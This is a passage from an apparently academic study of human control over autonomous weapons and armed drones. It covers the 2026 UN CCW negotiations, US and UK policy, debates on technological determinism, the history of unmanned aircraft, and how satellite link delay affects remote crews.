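The same weapon can count as autonomous in one attack and not in another. The United States (2020) gave the example of a missile that can recognise enemy tanks by itself. If an operator identifies a specific tank and fires the missile at it, the American military calls the missile semi-autonomous. If the operator sends the missile to loiter over an area and find a tank, the missile is an autonomous weapon.

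The United Nations talks have a similar but less tidy boundary. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states. The convention's Group of Governmental Experts adopted a set of elements for a possible instrument in September 2026. According to an automatic United Nations transcript of the last day, the Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, explained that the description of an autonomous weapon depends on what a system can do, and that the group did not adopt proposals based on what a system was designed for. People have chosen a "specific group of targets" only if they determined that group themselves, for example by identifying a particular formation. Naming a class of targets and letting the system choose within it is not enough.

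A crew has therefore selected its targets if it marks four trucks in a convoy and lets its missiles divide them up, but not if it tells the missiles to hit any military truck on the road. The American missile fired at one tank is harder to classify because it can still find others. That shot probably falls outside the description because the operator chose the tank, but a test based on capability could be read to include it.

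Suppose software finds a vehicle, labels it a rocket launcher and prompts the operator to confirm, and the operator approves every request within two seconds. On a literal reading, this is not an autonomous weapon because a human has intervened. The description of an autonomous weapon lists three functions (identifying, selecting and engaging), and Sari worries that a token human contribution to one of them could take a system outside that description. He would list only selecting and engaging, and treat identification as part of selection. The group had dropped "identify" in May 2025 and restored it that December.

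Sari's change would stop a government from relying on a minor human role in identification, but it would not clearly cover an operator who approves everything, since approving looks like selecting. The chair's explanation may be more useful here, because an operator who accepts suggestions without reading them has arguably not determined the targets. The drone in the West Point story is an easy case because it fired when nobody answered, so it needed no human input.

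The general law still requires an operator who decides in two seconds to do everything feasible to verify the target, and such an operator has hardly done so. This seems a bad combination, because the special rules on training, displays and limits do not apply to the system, yet the operator keeps a duty that the display may make impossible to fulfil.

### Checking a target after launch

Sari argues that if software selects the target, the operator cannot finish verifying it before launch. One of his examples is the Harpy, an Israeli munition that circles over an area, detects radar signals and compares them with a stored library. It dives on a match and breaks off the attack if the radar stops transmitting. People decide in advance that hostile radars are lawful targets and how close a match must be, but the munition itself establishes after launch that a particular signal comes from such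 a radar.

According to Sari, who disagrees, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) holds that people cannot hand legal judgements to a machine. Users must therefore be satisfied at activation that every strike the weapon might make, anywhere in its area and at any time while it is running, will be lawful. Sari replies that there is no particular object to judge at that point. The ICRC also holds that attackers must keep gathering information during an attack where feasible, but after launch only the weapon may be able to do so. Sari concludes that if people had to make every legal determination themselves, no autonomous weapon could be lawful, which the ICRC does not claim.

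Sari is right about what the operator cannot know at launch, but this matters less as the limits on area and time get tighter. A crew might reasonably be satisfied about every radar in an empty stretch of desert for the next ten minutes, but not about every radar in a town overnight, because a mobile radar might park beside a clinic and change the expected harm to civilians.

Sari sees three ways to deal with obligations that arise after launch. The weapon could return the decision to a person, make the assessment itself, or break off the attack whenever it cannot. He thinks current systems cannot weigh civilian harm against military advantage, and that returning the decision to a person is "operationally self-defeating" because it slows the attack. The objection about delay is weaker for a remotely piloted aircraft with a working link, whose crew may already be watching the area.

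### The proposed measures, one at a time

The experts' group on lethal autonomous weapon systems (GGE on LAWS) began 2026 with a draft, its *Rolling text* (2025), that required "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and listed five measures to achieve it. A hypothetical remote crew that releases a weapon like the Harpy to search for radars can illustrate what the measures would require of an operator.

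The draft requires the weapon to operate under a responsible chain of command and a human to assess the legal obligations. The crew would need to know who approved the search and for what kind of target. The draft leaves open whether a person has to make each legal assessment or only be accountable for it. Sari considers only the second reading workable, for the reasons he gives about verification after launch.

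The requirement that people be able to anticipate and control effects would demand the most of the crew. Those responsible must limit the scale of the operation, including the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. Somebody has to draw the search area, set the time limit and find out what else in the area sends out similar signals. By the last week of talks, the chair's proposal no longer mentioned the number of engagements. The Red Cross and several states asked for it to be restored, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript.

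The mission could not change significantly without a human, and the weapon could not enlarge its own search area, whether by learning or otherwise. For weapons, this largely settles the problem raised by the robotic ambulance that exceeded its limit. Near the end of the talks, Türkiye recorded a reservation about a related paragraph. According to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye reads the paragraph as allowing autonomous functions, including navigation and self-protection, within limits a person has already authorised. Self-protection could be a large exception if it covers firing at a radar that has locked on to the aircraft.

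**Timely deactivation.** The draft requires that users be able to deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" that it have a mechanism to destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself. The crew might need a way to call off the search while the link is working, but a timer would apparently be enough without a link, so the measure does not guarantee that anyone can stop a particular attack.

The crew could use the weapon only within a defined perimeter and only against military objects such as radars, not against people. By July 2026 the draft no longer restricted these weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) calls for restoring the restriction and gives the example of a civilian bus carrying soldiers. The bus may be a lawful target, but it becomes civilian again when it returns to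 ordinary use, perhaps before the weapon arrives. The July draft also lacked a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, which the ICRC wants.

The December draft would also require states to take measures such as training operators, providing understandable displays and reducing automation bias. Operators' ability to meet the draft's other requirements largely depends on these measures. For example, an operator who has never learned which civilian signals resemble those of a military radar cannot anticipate the weapon's effects, however carefully they draw the search area.

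### What the group adopted

Governments disagreed about whether such measures were duties. In the United Nations transcript, the Red Cross called them a minimum that applies to every autonomous weapon, with details that vary from case to case. Canada did not regard them as cumulative obligations. Bangladesh objected that wording such as "can limit" risked making safeguards optional.

States also argued over wording. The chair replaced "human judgement and control" with "control and human judgment". Israel welcomed the change because the older phrase could suggest continuous human control over the weapon. Britain also supported it, saying that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls that may be needed. Greece preferred the original but accepted the new wording. Singapore objected to a separate proposal that people keep the capacity to act on their judgement throughout an operation,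 because an air defence system may have only seconds to respond.

Even the Red Cross said that the law requires control over a weapon's effects in a specific attack, not necessarily direct control over the weapon itself. None of these governments proposed that every autonomous weapon have a crew like a Reaper's watching it until the attack ends.

The group formally adopted its report on 4 September. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) names Russia and the United States among the states that weakened the report. The final version does not mention design and development, ethical considerations, or predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability.

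Dropping predictability from the text could matter a great deal to an operator. Sari had argued shortly before that a task should go to a machine only if the operator can anticipate how the machine will perform it and account for the result afterwards. The adopted text still requires that people can understand the anticipated effects of these weapons in different circumstances, according to the chair's summary in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, another automatic transcript. That requirement partly overlaps with predictability, but it does not expressly require the weapons to behave predictably.

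### A mandate without a decision on legal force

On 21 November 2026 the Convention's Review Conference gave the experts' group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument. The legal news site Jurist reports that states will decide only after the drafting whether to make it a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. The Convention works by consensus, so a few opponents can block a treaty mandate that most members want.

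The United States favoured voluntary norms. Russia maintained that existing law already covers these weapons. According to the United Nations transcript, Russia had earlier called human control important for complying with that law, but wanted each state to decide what form the control takes. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating one.

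The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the result a significant step forward in a statement reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). The ICRC (2026) regretted the failure to agree on a clear and immediate mandate for a binding instrument. Both reactions are fair, since the group will now draft an instrument instead of only formulating elements of one, but crews flying today have no new legal duty as a result.

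### American and British policy

For American crews, the main policy on autonomy in weapons is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Sari's *Target Selection by AWS* (2026) quotes the directive's definition of an operator as a person "who operates a platform or weapon system", which is broad enough to include both members of a Reaper crew.

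The American directive covers semi-autonomous weapons as well as autonomous ones, including guided munitions that can select targets automatically (annotated text from the think tank CNAS, 2023). In this respect it is broader than the United Nations text. An aircraft whose software proposes targets for a person to approve could fall under the directive even if that approval kept it outside the United Nations description.

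But the directive excludes unarmed platforms and munitions that an operator guides manually, such as laser-guided ones. The Reaper's usual laser-guided strike is therefore largely outside it.

Autonomous weapons generally need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding. The directive exempts some operator-supervised weapons, including those that defend remotely piloted vehicles against material threats such as incoming missiles. It sets no fixed amount of human involvement. In a 2024 submission to the United Nations, the United States similarly rejected definitions based on levels of autonomy because advances in technology could make them obsolete. This flexibility is sensible for a policy that covers everything from ships to small drones, but it gives operators no numerical standard to cite when a system allows them too little time.

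In its 2022 policy on military AI, Britain's Ministry of Defence opposes weapons that would operate without "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement throughout their lifecycle". "Involvement" is a looser word than "control", though the policy extends it to design and testing as well as use. In the United Nations transcript, Britain warns against focusing too narrowly on responsibility at a single point in that lifecycle. This position is more detailed than the assurance that campaigners criticised in 2013, that people would always control British weapons, and it puts less emphasis on the operator.

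Under the American directive, the West Point drone is an autonomous weapon because it can fire without an operator's approval, and its designers would normally have needed senior approval. Under the British policy, officials would have to ask whether humans had been meaningfully involved from design to use, including in the decision to treat the operator's silence as consent. Neither policy specifies how many seconds the operator should have had to object.

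## Whether technology determines the operator's role: theories and the history of unmanned aircraft

American and British policies leave open how long an operator has to decide, what the screen shows and how much training the job requires. One view is that technology settles these matters, because an aircraft's camera, data link and autopilot determine what kind of operator it needs. On this view, better software will reduce the operator's share of the work whatever generals or diplomats prefer. The rival view is that armed forces choose the operator's role and could have chosen a different one. Anyone drafting rules on human control needs to know which view is closer to the truth, because rules can do little if nobody controls how the role develops.

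### What people mean by determinism

People use the name "technological determinism" for several claims, and it is possible to accept some of them and reject the rest.

The boldest claim is that technology develops in a fixed order. The economist Heilbroner (1967), in *Do Machines Make History?*, argued that the steam mill follows the hand mill because it is the next stage in the only sequence technology can follow. He pointed out that inventors often arrive at the same invention at about the same time, that most advances are small steps, and that scientists can roughly predict what machines will be able to do in 25 or even 50 years. He thought the order arises because machines cannot advance far beyond what people know or what other industries can make. James Watt and Matthew Boulton, for example, struggled to get the piston of their steam engine to fit its cylinder. If the claim holds for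 unmanned aircraft, programmes everywhere should pass through the same stages, presumably from remote control to flight without human help.

Heilbroner also argued that a technology imposes a particular kind of workforce and supervision. Craftsmen ran hand mills at home and kept their own hours, whereas steam mills needed less skilled workers, all in one building and on the machine's schedule. If the same holds for aircraft, two armed forces that buy the same model should have similar crews under similar supervision.

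That prediction stretches Heilbroner's argument, because he was writing about production and deliberately left out military technology. He also hedged the argument more than his reputation suggests. He repeated a warning against crediting the typewriter with bringing women into offices, since Japan had women office workers but hardly any typewriters. He accepted that designers consider workers' education and wages, so a machine reflects social relations as well as shaping them. He called his position "soft determinism", a phrase he took from William James.

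The political scientist Bruce Bimber later sorted determinist writing into three groups. *Nomological* accounts hold that the laws of nature and the existing state of technology leave only one possible future. *Normative* accounts hold that a society has made efficiency its overriding standard and no longer argues about its aims. Accounts of *unintended consequences* hold only that technology has effects that nobody foresaw or can control. Bimber thought that only nomological accounts count as determinism, because a society can change its standards and many kinds of human action have unforeseen effects.

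Bimber's distinction is useful for drones because their unintended effects are easy to find but prove much less than people sometimes suppose. Engineers built the video link so that a crew could see, but it also let senior officers watch and start giving instructions, a practice Duray complained about and called "reach-in". Few people planned this, but a commander can forbid it, so it does not show that the link determines who makes the decisions.

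### Three rival accounts

MacKenzie and Wajcman's *The social shaping of technology* (1999), a collection that includes work on military technology, challenges the idea that technical change follows its own logic. They argue that social context affects a technology at a fundamental level, including its design. A "social shaping" account predicts that the operator's job will differ between organisations with different interests and traditions, even when the hardware is the same.

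Technology often looks as if it has a direction, which Donald MacKenzie explains as a self-fulfilling prophecy. People put money, careers and reputations into the technology they expect to succeed, so it improves while the neglected alternatives do not, and the expectation comes true. Fino (2015) sets out this explanation in *All the Missiles Work*, a study of military innovation by an American fighter pilot.

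The historian Thomas Hughes tried to accommodate both sides with the idea of technological momentum. People can easily shape a young technology, but a mature one is hard to redirect because factories, training schools and careers depend on it. Hughes's original case was the German chemical firm I.G. Farben, which spent heavily on making petrol from coal. When the Depression removed the market, the firm turned to the Nazi government for protection, partly because it had invested so much in the process. Applied to drones, the idea implies that the operator's role is easy to change at first and becomes steadily harder to change.

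Fino thinks Hughes's account of the process is too one-directional. The Air Force's F-4 Phantom fighter relied entirely on missiles for air combat, and senior officers stood by the missiles despite their poor record over Vietnam. In 1967 a few relatively junior officers got a gun mounted under the aircraft anyway. A mature system can therefore still change course, although in this case it took a war and these officers' persistence.

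The philosophers of technology Don Ihde and Peter-Paul Verbeek ask instead how a tool changes its user's perception. Ihde often uses the example of the telescope, which enlarges the moon but removes it from its place in the sky. Verbeek discusses the ultrasound scan in pregnancy. Because the scan shows the foetus as a separate patient with measurable features, parents face decisions they would not otherwise have faced, though they still make those decisions themselves. This "mediation theory" predicts that drone crews in any organisation will share certain habits of seeing, because they all look down through a narrow, silent picture, but that they may act differently on what they see. Purchasing records cannot test this prediction because they do not record what crews noticed.

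### Programmes that came and went

The history of unmanned aircraft is a fairly good test of the claim that technology develops in a fixed order. Chandler (2014) objects to histories that depict unmanned aircraft as a tree growing towards the modern drone. Her dissertation, *Drone Flight and Failure*, instead describes ruptures and failures in American projects between 1936 and 1973, and the record largely supports her account.

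In 1936 the US Navy gave the code name "drone" to a programme for radio-controlled aircraft, which it wanted as targets for anti-aircraft gunners. During the Second World War the same work produced the first television-guided weapons, which the Navy used briefly. An operator in another aircraft watched a picture from the drone's nose and steered it into the target, roughly as a first-person-view pilot does in Ukraine. The Navy did not develop this method further after the war, and the next important American drones took photographs on film.

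Ehrhard (2010), in *Air Force UAVs*, explains how Air Force reconnaissance drones came about. In May 1960, the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane and put its pilot, Francis Gary Powers, on trial. A drone could take the same pictures without risking a pilot's capture. The Air Force approved a $70 million reconnaissance drone called Red Wagon, but the Pentagon's head of research, Harold Brown, blocked it to save the money for a fast crewed aircraft. The drone's supporters then bypassed him. The National Reconnaissance Office, a spy agency whose name was secret, paid about $1 million to convert four target drones, and the first system was ready in 91 days.

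The Air Force had trouble finding a command to operate the drone later called Lightning Bug. The head of Tactical Air Command, which flew the fighters, wanted nothing to do with unmanned aircraft. Several offices in Strategic Air Command, which flew the bombers, also refused before its director of operations accepted immediately. A modified C-130 transport launched and controlled the drone, which came down by parachute. Its first seven missions over China, in 1964, brought back two reels of film. The drone went on to fly more than 3,000 missions over Southeast Asia.

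When China shot down one of the drones that November, the story made the front page of the *New York Times* but caused little fuss, as the programme's sponsors had hoped. Ehrhard doubts that the drones saved many pilots, however, because commanders would not have sent crewed aircraft to most of the places the drones went.

The most ambitious drone of the period, Lockheed's D-21, needed no operator after launch. It was designed to fly at four times the speed of sound at 100,000 feet, steering by the stars. It flew four missions over China between 1969 and 1971. On the first, the guidance failed and the aircraft continued across China until it ran out of fuel somewhere over Siberia. The second and third flights went as planned, but the Navy lost both packages of film at sea, one after its parachute failed and the other when a frigate ran over it. The aircraft disappeared on the fourth mission.

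A rival project called Compass Arrow took five years instead of 18 months, and its cost rose from $35 million to $250 million. President Nixon then stopped flights over China to prepare for his visit there, so Compass Arrow never flew a mission. By 1974 satellites were doing most of the reconnaissance, and the National Reconnaissance Office gave its aircraft away.

This is hardly the order that a determinist would expect. The Navy had a human steering by television in 1944. The D-21 flew itself in 1969, at level 10 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, with nobody able to correct it. The Predator arrived over Bosnia in the mid-1990s with a pilot who flew it through a camera and landed it by hand. Over those fifty years, the person left the controls and then came back. (The D-21 only took photographs, so nobody had handed it a decision to kill. But it is still an awkward case for anyone who sees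 autonomy as a ladder that armed forces only climb.)

A determinist could reply that the Predator was not possible until its components were available, and this reply has some force. Ehrhard says the lack of a cheap and reliable way to find an aircraft's position held drones back for decades, until satellite navigation provided one. A crew on another continent also needs a satellite link that can carry live video, which the drones of the 1960s did not have. Fino makes a similar point about intercontinental missiles, which the United States and the Soviet Union developed at about the same time despite having very different societies. Knowledge and components therefore probably set the earliest date at which a given kind of drone is possible, but they did not determine Brown's preference for a crewed aircraft, Nixon's trip to China, or the operator's return.

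### Pilots, secretaries of defence and belief in the future

A popular explanation for the slow progress of drones is that the Air Force was run by pilots who did not want to be replaced. Fino quotes several versions of it, including a former Pentagon analyst's joke that no fighter pilot would pick up a girl in a bar by saying he flew a drone. In April 2008 the defence secretary, Robert Gates, said that getting more surveillance aircraft to Iraq and Afghanistan had been "like pulling teeth". Two months later he dismissed the Air Force's chief of staff and its civilian head. Fino connects the dismissals to this dispute, though Gates publicly blamed the service's careless handling of nuclear weapons.

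Ehrhard thinks the popular story is wrong. He says the Air Force invested in drones fairly consistently for thirty years, much of it in secret, and that rivalry between its bomber and fighter commands encouraged new prototypes. General Curtis LeMay stopped a drone flight over Cuba during the 1962 missile crisis on the advice of a drone enthusiast who wanted to keep the aircraft secret for use against the Soviet Union. Ehrhard had reason to favor the Air Force, since he was an adviser to its chief of staff when he published this account, and the publisher was an institute founded by the Air Force Association. But the spending and the cancelled projects are on record, and he acknowledges the failures.

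The two accounts are compatible if resistance to drones had less to do with flying than with money and control. LeMay also dismissed intercontinental missiles, and the historian Neil Sheehan, cited by Fino, attributes this to LeMay's fear that they would take funds from bombers. In 2001 the CIA and the Air Force argued over who would control the armed Predator and who would pay the $2 million to arm it, until a White House official had to step in.

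Jacquelyn Schneider and Julia MacDonald use beliefs to explain why the American arsenal has so many remotely controlled aircraft, when it could have had more unmanned weapons of other kinds, such as missiles and mines. The Hoover Institution's summary of their book says they reject explanations based on capacity or structure, and point instead to service identities and to beliefs about casualties, military revolutions and technological determinism itself. In *The Hand Behind Unmanned*, a review of the book in Strategic Studies Quarterly, Wes Hutto describes a Marine who told colleagues that it made no difference whether they thought crewed or unmanned aircraft were better, because "Unmanned is the future". If enough people in such meetings agree, unmanned aircraft get the funding and the prediction comes true.

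They argue that the Air Force has felt insecure ever since it became a separate service, and so took over the drone missions of the wars after 2001 before anyone else could. This seems to explain why a service run by pilots would want pilotless aircraft, and may also help explain why it insisted on putting pilots in charge of them.

Hutto has reasonable doubts about the argument. The champions of particular weapons succeeded only when a war suited them, and Vietnam, the Gulf War and the attacks of September 2001 seem to have mattered as much as anyone's beliefs. In *Innovation, technology and security*, Vincent (2019) reaches a mixed conclusion about the Predator. He describes an uncertain process in which institutional pressure, technical development and outside events affected one another, and he identifies the hunt for Osama bin Laden as an important stimulus to arming the aircraft.

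Wiesner (2017), in *A Sociology of the Drone*, notes that researchers have not established that Western publics are especially unwilling to accept military deaths. Politicians nevertheless expect voters to punish them for casualties, which makes weapons that keep soldiers away from the fighting attractive. In a 2013 German survey that she cites, only 19 per cent of those who favoured armed drones gave the protection of their own soldiers as a reason. The survey covers one country in one year, and open questions tend to produce low figures, but the result doesn't suggest overwhelming public demand.

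### One maker, two services

General Atomics built the Predator and Reaper for the US Air Force and the MQ-1C Gray Eagle for the Army, which chose it in 2005. The Gray Eagle is closely related to the Predator and carries the same Hellfire missile, but the two services gave their operators very different jobs.

| | Air Force Predator and Reaper | Army Gray Eagle |
|---|---|---|
| Person flying | An officer, at first one already trained on crewed aircraft | An enlisted soldier trained only on unmanned aircraft |
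| Controls | Stick, throttle and pedals | Mainly keyboard and mouse |
| Landing | By hand for most of their service | Automatic from the start |
| Usual place of the mission crew | The United States, by satellite | In or near the war zone, with the unit they support |

Satellite delay does not explain the difference in landing, because it did not affect the Air Force's launch crews, who worked beside the runway. They could have had automatic landing too. The technology existed by the late 1990s, when the Air Force's own Global Hawk, a large unarmed surveillance aircraft from another maker, was taking off and landing by itself.

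The difference in dates partly explains why the Army chose automatic landing and the Air Force landed its aircraft by hand. The Predator began as a quick demonstration project, and its control station imitated a cockpit because pilots were going to use it. By the time the Army placed its order, automatic landing was an ordinary requirement. But the Air Force was still buying Reapers in those years and landing them by hand. Hughes's concept of momentum fits this well. The Air Force already had the stations, the instructors and a supply of pilots, and changing any one of them meant changing the others.

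The two services also had different ideas of what a drone is. The Army saw it as equipment that belonged to a ground unit, like its artillery, and the Army has long trained enlisted soldiers to operate complicated equipment. The Air Force saw it as an aircraft that shared the sky with other aircraft and dropped bombs, and Air Force officers fly those. Both positions are defensible, since an experienced pilot probably understands weather, airspace and radio calls better at first, while a soldier who has only flown drones has no cockpit habits to unlearn.

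Global Hawk flew largely by itself and its operators used a keyboard and mouse, yet for years the Air Force reserved the job for trained pilots. Automation alone therefore did not open the job to enlisted airmen. When the Air Force decided in December 2015 to let enlisted airmen fly a drone, it began with Global Hawk, which suggests that automation made the change easier. But the Air Force was also badly short of drone pilots at the time, and the shortage probably mattered at least as much.

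The comparison is strong evidence against the idea that an aircraft determines its operator's rank, training or workplace, because both arrangements used nearly identical aircraft for years in the same wars. It also shows that much of the human role can change while the weapon stays the same, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to write rules about training and displays.

It doesn't rule out softer forms of determinism, though. Both services divided the work between one person for the aircraft and one for the sensor, and both needed maintainers, analysts and a data link. The link has limits that no organisation can change. A geostationary satellite is about 36,000 kilometres up, so even at the speed of light a picture takes roughly a quarter of a second to reach a distant crew, and the crew's command takes as long to get back. The Air Force also eventually automated the Reaper's landings,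 so a determinist can fairly say that the better method was adopted in the end. But that took well over a decade, and the pilot of a Reaper is still an officer.

Both services had a person fire the weapons, but they answer to the same Pentagon and laws. Their agreement might come from policy or from what the software of the time could do, so the comparison cannot settle who should fire the weapons.

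### Is full autonomy inevitable?

Many people also expect that humans will no longer fire the weapons. *Technological determinism(s) and the study of war*, a 2019 article, warns that even military historians can slip into determinism without noticing, which is easier still when writing about the future. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) reported that many scholars thought lethal autonomous systems would enter warfare gradually, some because they were determinists and others because they considered it realistic. *Post-Westgate SWAT* (2014), a monograph on military robots, maintains that faster machines will "inevitably" compromise the principle of having a human at the point of firing, and that cheap civilian components make an effective ban highly unlikely.

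Speed and cheap parts do not make anything inevitable by themselves, because an armed force can own fast software and not use it. The argument for inevitability is much stronger when it includes rivalry, and it does not require technology to have a will of its own. Approving each shot causes delay and depends on a link, both of which Hepworth and colleagues objected to, and one operator can attend to only a few aircraft. If one side removes that operator and gains an advantage, the other may have to do the same or lose, whatever either would have preferred.

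A simple model shows what the argument depends on. Suppose each of two rivals has a payoff of zero when both keep human approval. Let *a* be what one side gains by removing approval while the other keeps it, *l* what a side loses by keeping approval when the other has removed it, and *c* the harm from the extra mistakes that unsupervised weapons make, such as hitting civilians or friendly troops, or starting a wider war.

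- If *a* and *l* are both greater than *c*, each side does better by removing approval whatever the other does. Both remove it, and both end up worse off by *c* than when they started.
- If *l* is greater than *c* but *a* is smaller, each side wants to do what the other does. Restraint can last, provided that each can trust or check the other.
- If *c* is greater than both, each side keeps its operators out of self-interest.

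Automation is inevitable only when both advantages exceed *c*, and their sizes vary greatly between tasks. For a warship shooting at incoming missiles over open sea, *l* is the loss of the ship and *c* is usually small, which helps explain why navies automated that task long ago. When a Reaper crew has watched a house for three weeks before a strike on one man in a town, gaining a few seconds is worth little and a mistake is serious.

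The best reply is that *c* will keep falling, because software is improving quickly and may at some point identify targets more accurately than a tired crew. This is a serious argument, and the case for human control should not rest on machines being bad at the job. But part of *c* depends on politics and law, including what courts, allies and voters do to a government after a massacre that nobody specifically ordered. A treaty could raise this part of *c* and let rivals check on each other, which matters most where each side only wants to match the other.

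The history of weapons treaties gives some support to both sides. In 1995 states banned lasers designed to blind people, before such lasers had become ordinary equipment, under the convention under which they now discuss autonomous weapons. Blinding lasers were not especially useful, but more than 160 states also gave up anti-personnel mines, which were. In 2025, with a war nearby, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states announced that they would leave the mine ban.

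Csernatoni, Broeders and colleagues (2025) argue in *Myth, Power, and Agency* that stories about an unstoppable technology serve the companies and officials who tell them, because such stories make a choice look inevitable and leave less room for debate. Marijn Hoijtink, one of the contributors, adds that armed forces have learned from Silicon Valley to treat every failed experiment as a lesson on the way to success. If so, they will not treat any failure as evidence that the weapon was a bad idea.

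A prediction can be true even if somebody profits from it, and the essay is weaker on the pressure from rivals than on the rhetoric. A Ukrainian officer facing Russian drones has reason to want faster weapons, whatever venture capitalists say. Still, confident forecasts have a poor record. Ehrhard recounts that in 1956 an Air Force general told industrialists that crewed combat aircraft would become technically obsolete except for certain missions. In 1969 General William Westmoreland foresaw a battlefield on which computers and data links would find and target enemies almost instantly. The Americans built a similar system along the Ho Chi Minh Trail, with sensors, a computer in Thailand and bombers on call. According to Fino, North Vietnam made it useless in late 1971 by moving in missiles and fighters to threaten the bombers.

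Such failures cast more doubt on the predicted timing than on the predicted direction. Westmoreland's description would fit parts of Ukraine today, but he wrongly assumed that opponents would not adapt. Some adaptations, such as jamming links, make autonomy more attractive, while others, such as dressing soldiers as civilians or building decoys, make human judgement more valuable.

Autonomous weapons such as the Harpy already exist, and somebody will go on using them, but how far they will spread and for which targets is still open. Believing that their spread is inevitable can help bring it about. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) opens with a remark by the historians Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen that such beliefs have real consequences when influential people hold them. Planners who expect the operator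 to be gone in ten years have little reason to pay for a link that is harder to jam, a display that shows how uncertain its information is, or enough crews to let people rest. The remaining operators will then perform badly, and their mistakes will seem to prove the planners right.

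## How the sensor and the data link change control: measurements and accident records

Planners can decide how many crews to train and what their screens show, but every remote crew faces two limits that planners cannot remove. Radio signals cannot travel faster than light, and one picture cannot show a whole town sharply. The effects of these limits can be roughly estimated with simple arithmetic. Accident records add evidence about the rest of the equipment, especially the control station, where designers have had much more freedom.

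### What a remote crew loses and gains

A pilot in a cockpit can hear hail on the fuselage, feel turbulence and smell a fire. A remote pilot has to read nearly all of this from displays. "It was like I had lost four of my five senses," says a pilot quoted in Merlin's *Human Factors in Accidents Involving Remotely Piloted Aircraft*. Hobbs's *Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems* quotes another, whose aircraft should have stopped climbing at 5,000 feet. The throttle had stuck, and the pilot realised that the aircraft was still climbing only when the display showed it 300 feet too high. Another remote pilot apparently did not know that the aircraft was upside down shortly before it crashed.

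Airline pilots make mistakes fairly often but catch most of them quickly. Shively, Hobbs and colleagues (2015) suggest in *Human performance considerations for Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems (RPAS)* that distance from the aircraft may make mistakes harder for remote pilots to catch.

Designers can replace some of the missing cues if they anticipate the need for them. In November 2015 a bearing failed in a Reaper near Kandahar, and the engine lost power. The crew had missed the high oil pressure that accompanied the failure because no alarm sounded. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, crews who re-created the flight for the investigators missed it too, so the mistake was probably due more to the display than to the crew.

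A remote crew can watch one place for hours, zoom in, see body heat at night with an infrared camera and replay a recording. It can also have more people helping in the cockpit than a single-seat fighter pilot can. On 31 August 2025, a Reaper lost its engine over the Middle East while a crew in South Dakota was flying it. The pilot at the controls had just taken over so that a colleague could go to the toilet. The colleague returned and acted as a safety observer, a second observer checked the crew's work on the checklists, and another pilot took over the calls to air traffic control. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report*, a liaison officer told the crew to aim for a soft landing. The report and White's (2026) *US destroyed a lost Reaper drone after hard landing in Middle East* both describe how the crew glided for nearly ten minutes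 and put the aircraft down close to the spot they had chosen.

But more people do not always help. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Report* describes a Reaper that crashed into the sea in September 2023 after an inexperienced pilot made mistakes and an overbearing supervisor made them worse.

### How long the delay is

Geostationary satellites orbit so high that a signal relayed through one takes at least 0.24 seconds each way, so the operator sees the effect of a command no sooner than 0.48 seconds after sending it.

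Equipment adds to the delay caused by distance. Hobbs puts the delay for a command sent through a nearby ground antenna at about 0.1 seconds, nearly all of it from signal processing at either end. He puts the round trip by satellite at one second or more, so roughly half of that second is not due to the distance to the satellite.

Video compression accounts for some of the rest. Uncompressed colour video at 1,280 by 720 pixels and 30 frames a second requires about 660 million bits a second. If the link carries five million, the encoder has to remove more than 99 per cent of the data, which takes time and can lose detail.

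No single geostationary satellite covers both Nevada and the Persian Gulf, so the signal must travel part of the way by cable or through a second satellite. Ten thousand kilometres of optical fibre adds only about 0.1 seconds to the round trip. A second satellite adds at least 0.48 seconds, which would bring Hobbs's figure of one second to about 1.5.

| Link | Round trip | Car at 50 km/h moves | Person walking at 5 km/h moves |
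|---|---|---|---|
| Nearby ground antenna | 0.2 s | 3 m | 0.3 m |
| One satellite, physical minimum | 0.48 s | 7 m | 0.7 m |
| One satellite, with processing | 1.0 s | 14 m | 1.4 m |
| Two satellites, with processing | 1.5 s | 21 m | 2.1 m |

With the longest delay, a sensor operator who points the camera at a car's position on the screen will aim 21 metres behind the car. Software on the aircraft can largely solve this problem by following the car once the operator has selected it, but the operator still sees events late. A child running out of a doorway at three metres a second would cover four and a half metres before the laser could move, even if the operator reacted instantly. Unless the planners had already allowed for the delay, it would have used up a fifth of the seven seconds that Duray's crew had to confirm the man on the motorcycle.

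The delay also affects conversations with air traffic control, because the pilot's voice usually reaches controllers through the aircraft's radio. One pilot told Hobbs's team about waiting for a gap in busy radio traffic and pressing the button, but the gap closed before the signal arrived. American policy for air traffic control requires the average delay to be under 0.25 seconds each way, and relaying the signal through a single satellite takes nearly that long.

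### Why pilots over-correct

Suppose an aircraft is 4 metres left of the runway's centreline. The pilot steers right at one metre a second for every metre of error on the screen, and the total delay, including the pilot's reaction time, is one second.

During the first second the screen still shows an error of 4 metres, so the pilot steers right at 4 metres a second. By the end of that second the aircraft is on the centreline, but the screen shows it 4 metres to the left. The pilot therefore keeps steering right, more gently as the displayed error shrinks. After two seconds the screen shows the aircraft on the centreline, but it is actually 2 metres to the right.

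A simple equation covers the general case. Let *e* be the error, *k* the strength of the pilot's correction and *τ* the total delay:

*de/dt* = −*k* · *e*(*t* − *τ*)

What happens depends on *k* multiplied by *τ*:

- Below about 0.37, the error shrinks without any overshoot.
- Between 0.37 and 1.57, the aircraft swings from side to side, less each time.
- Above 1.57, the swings grow.

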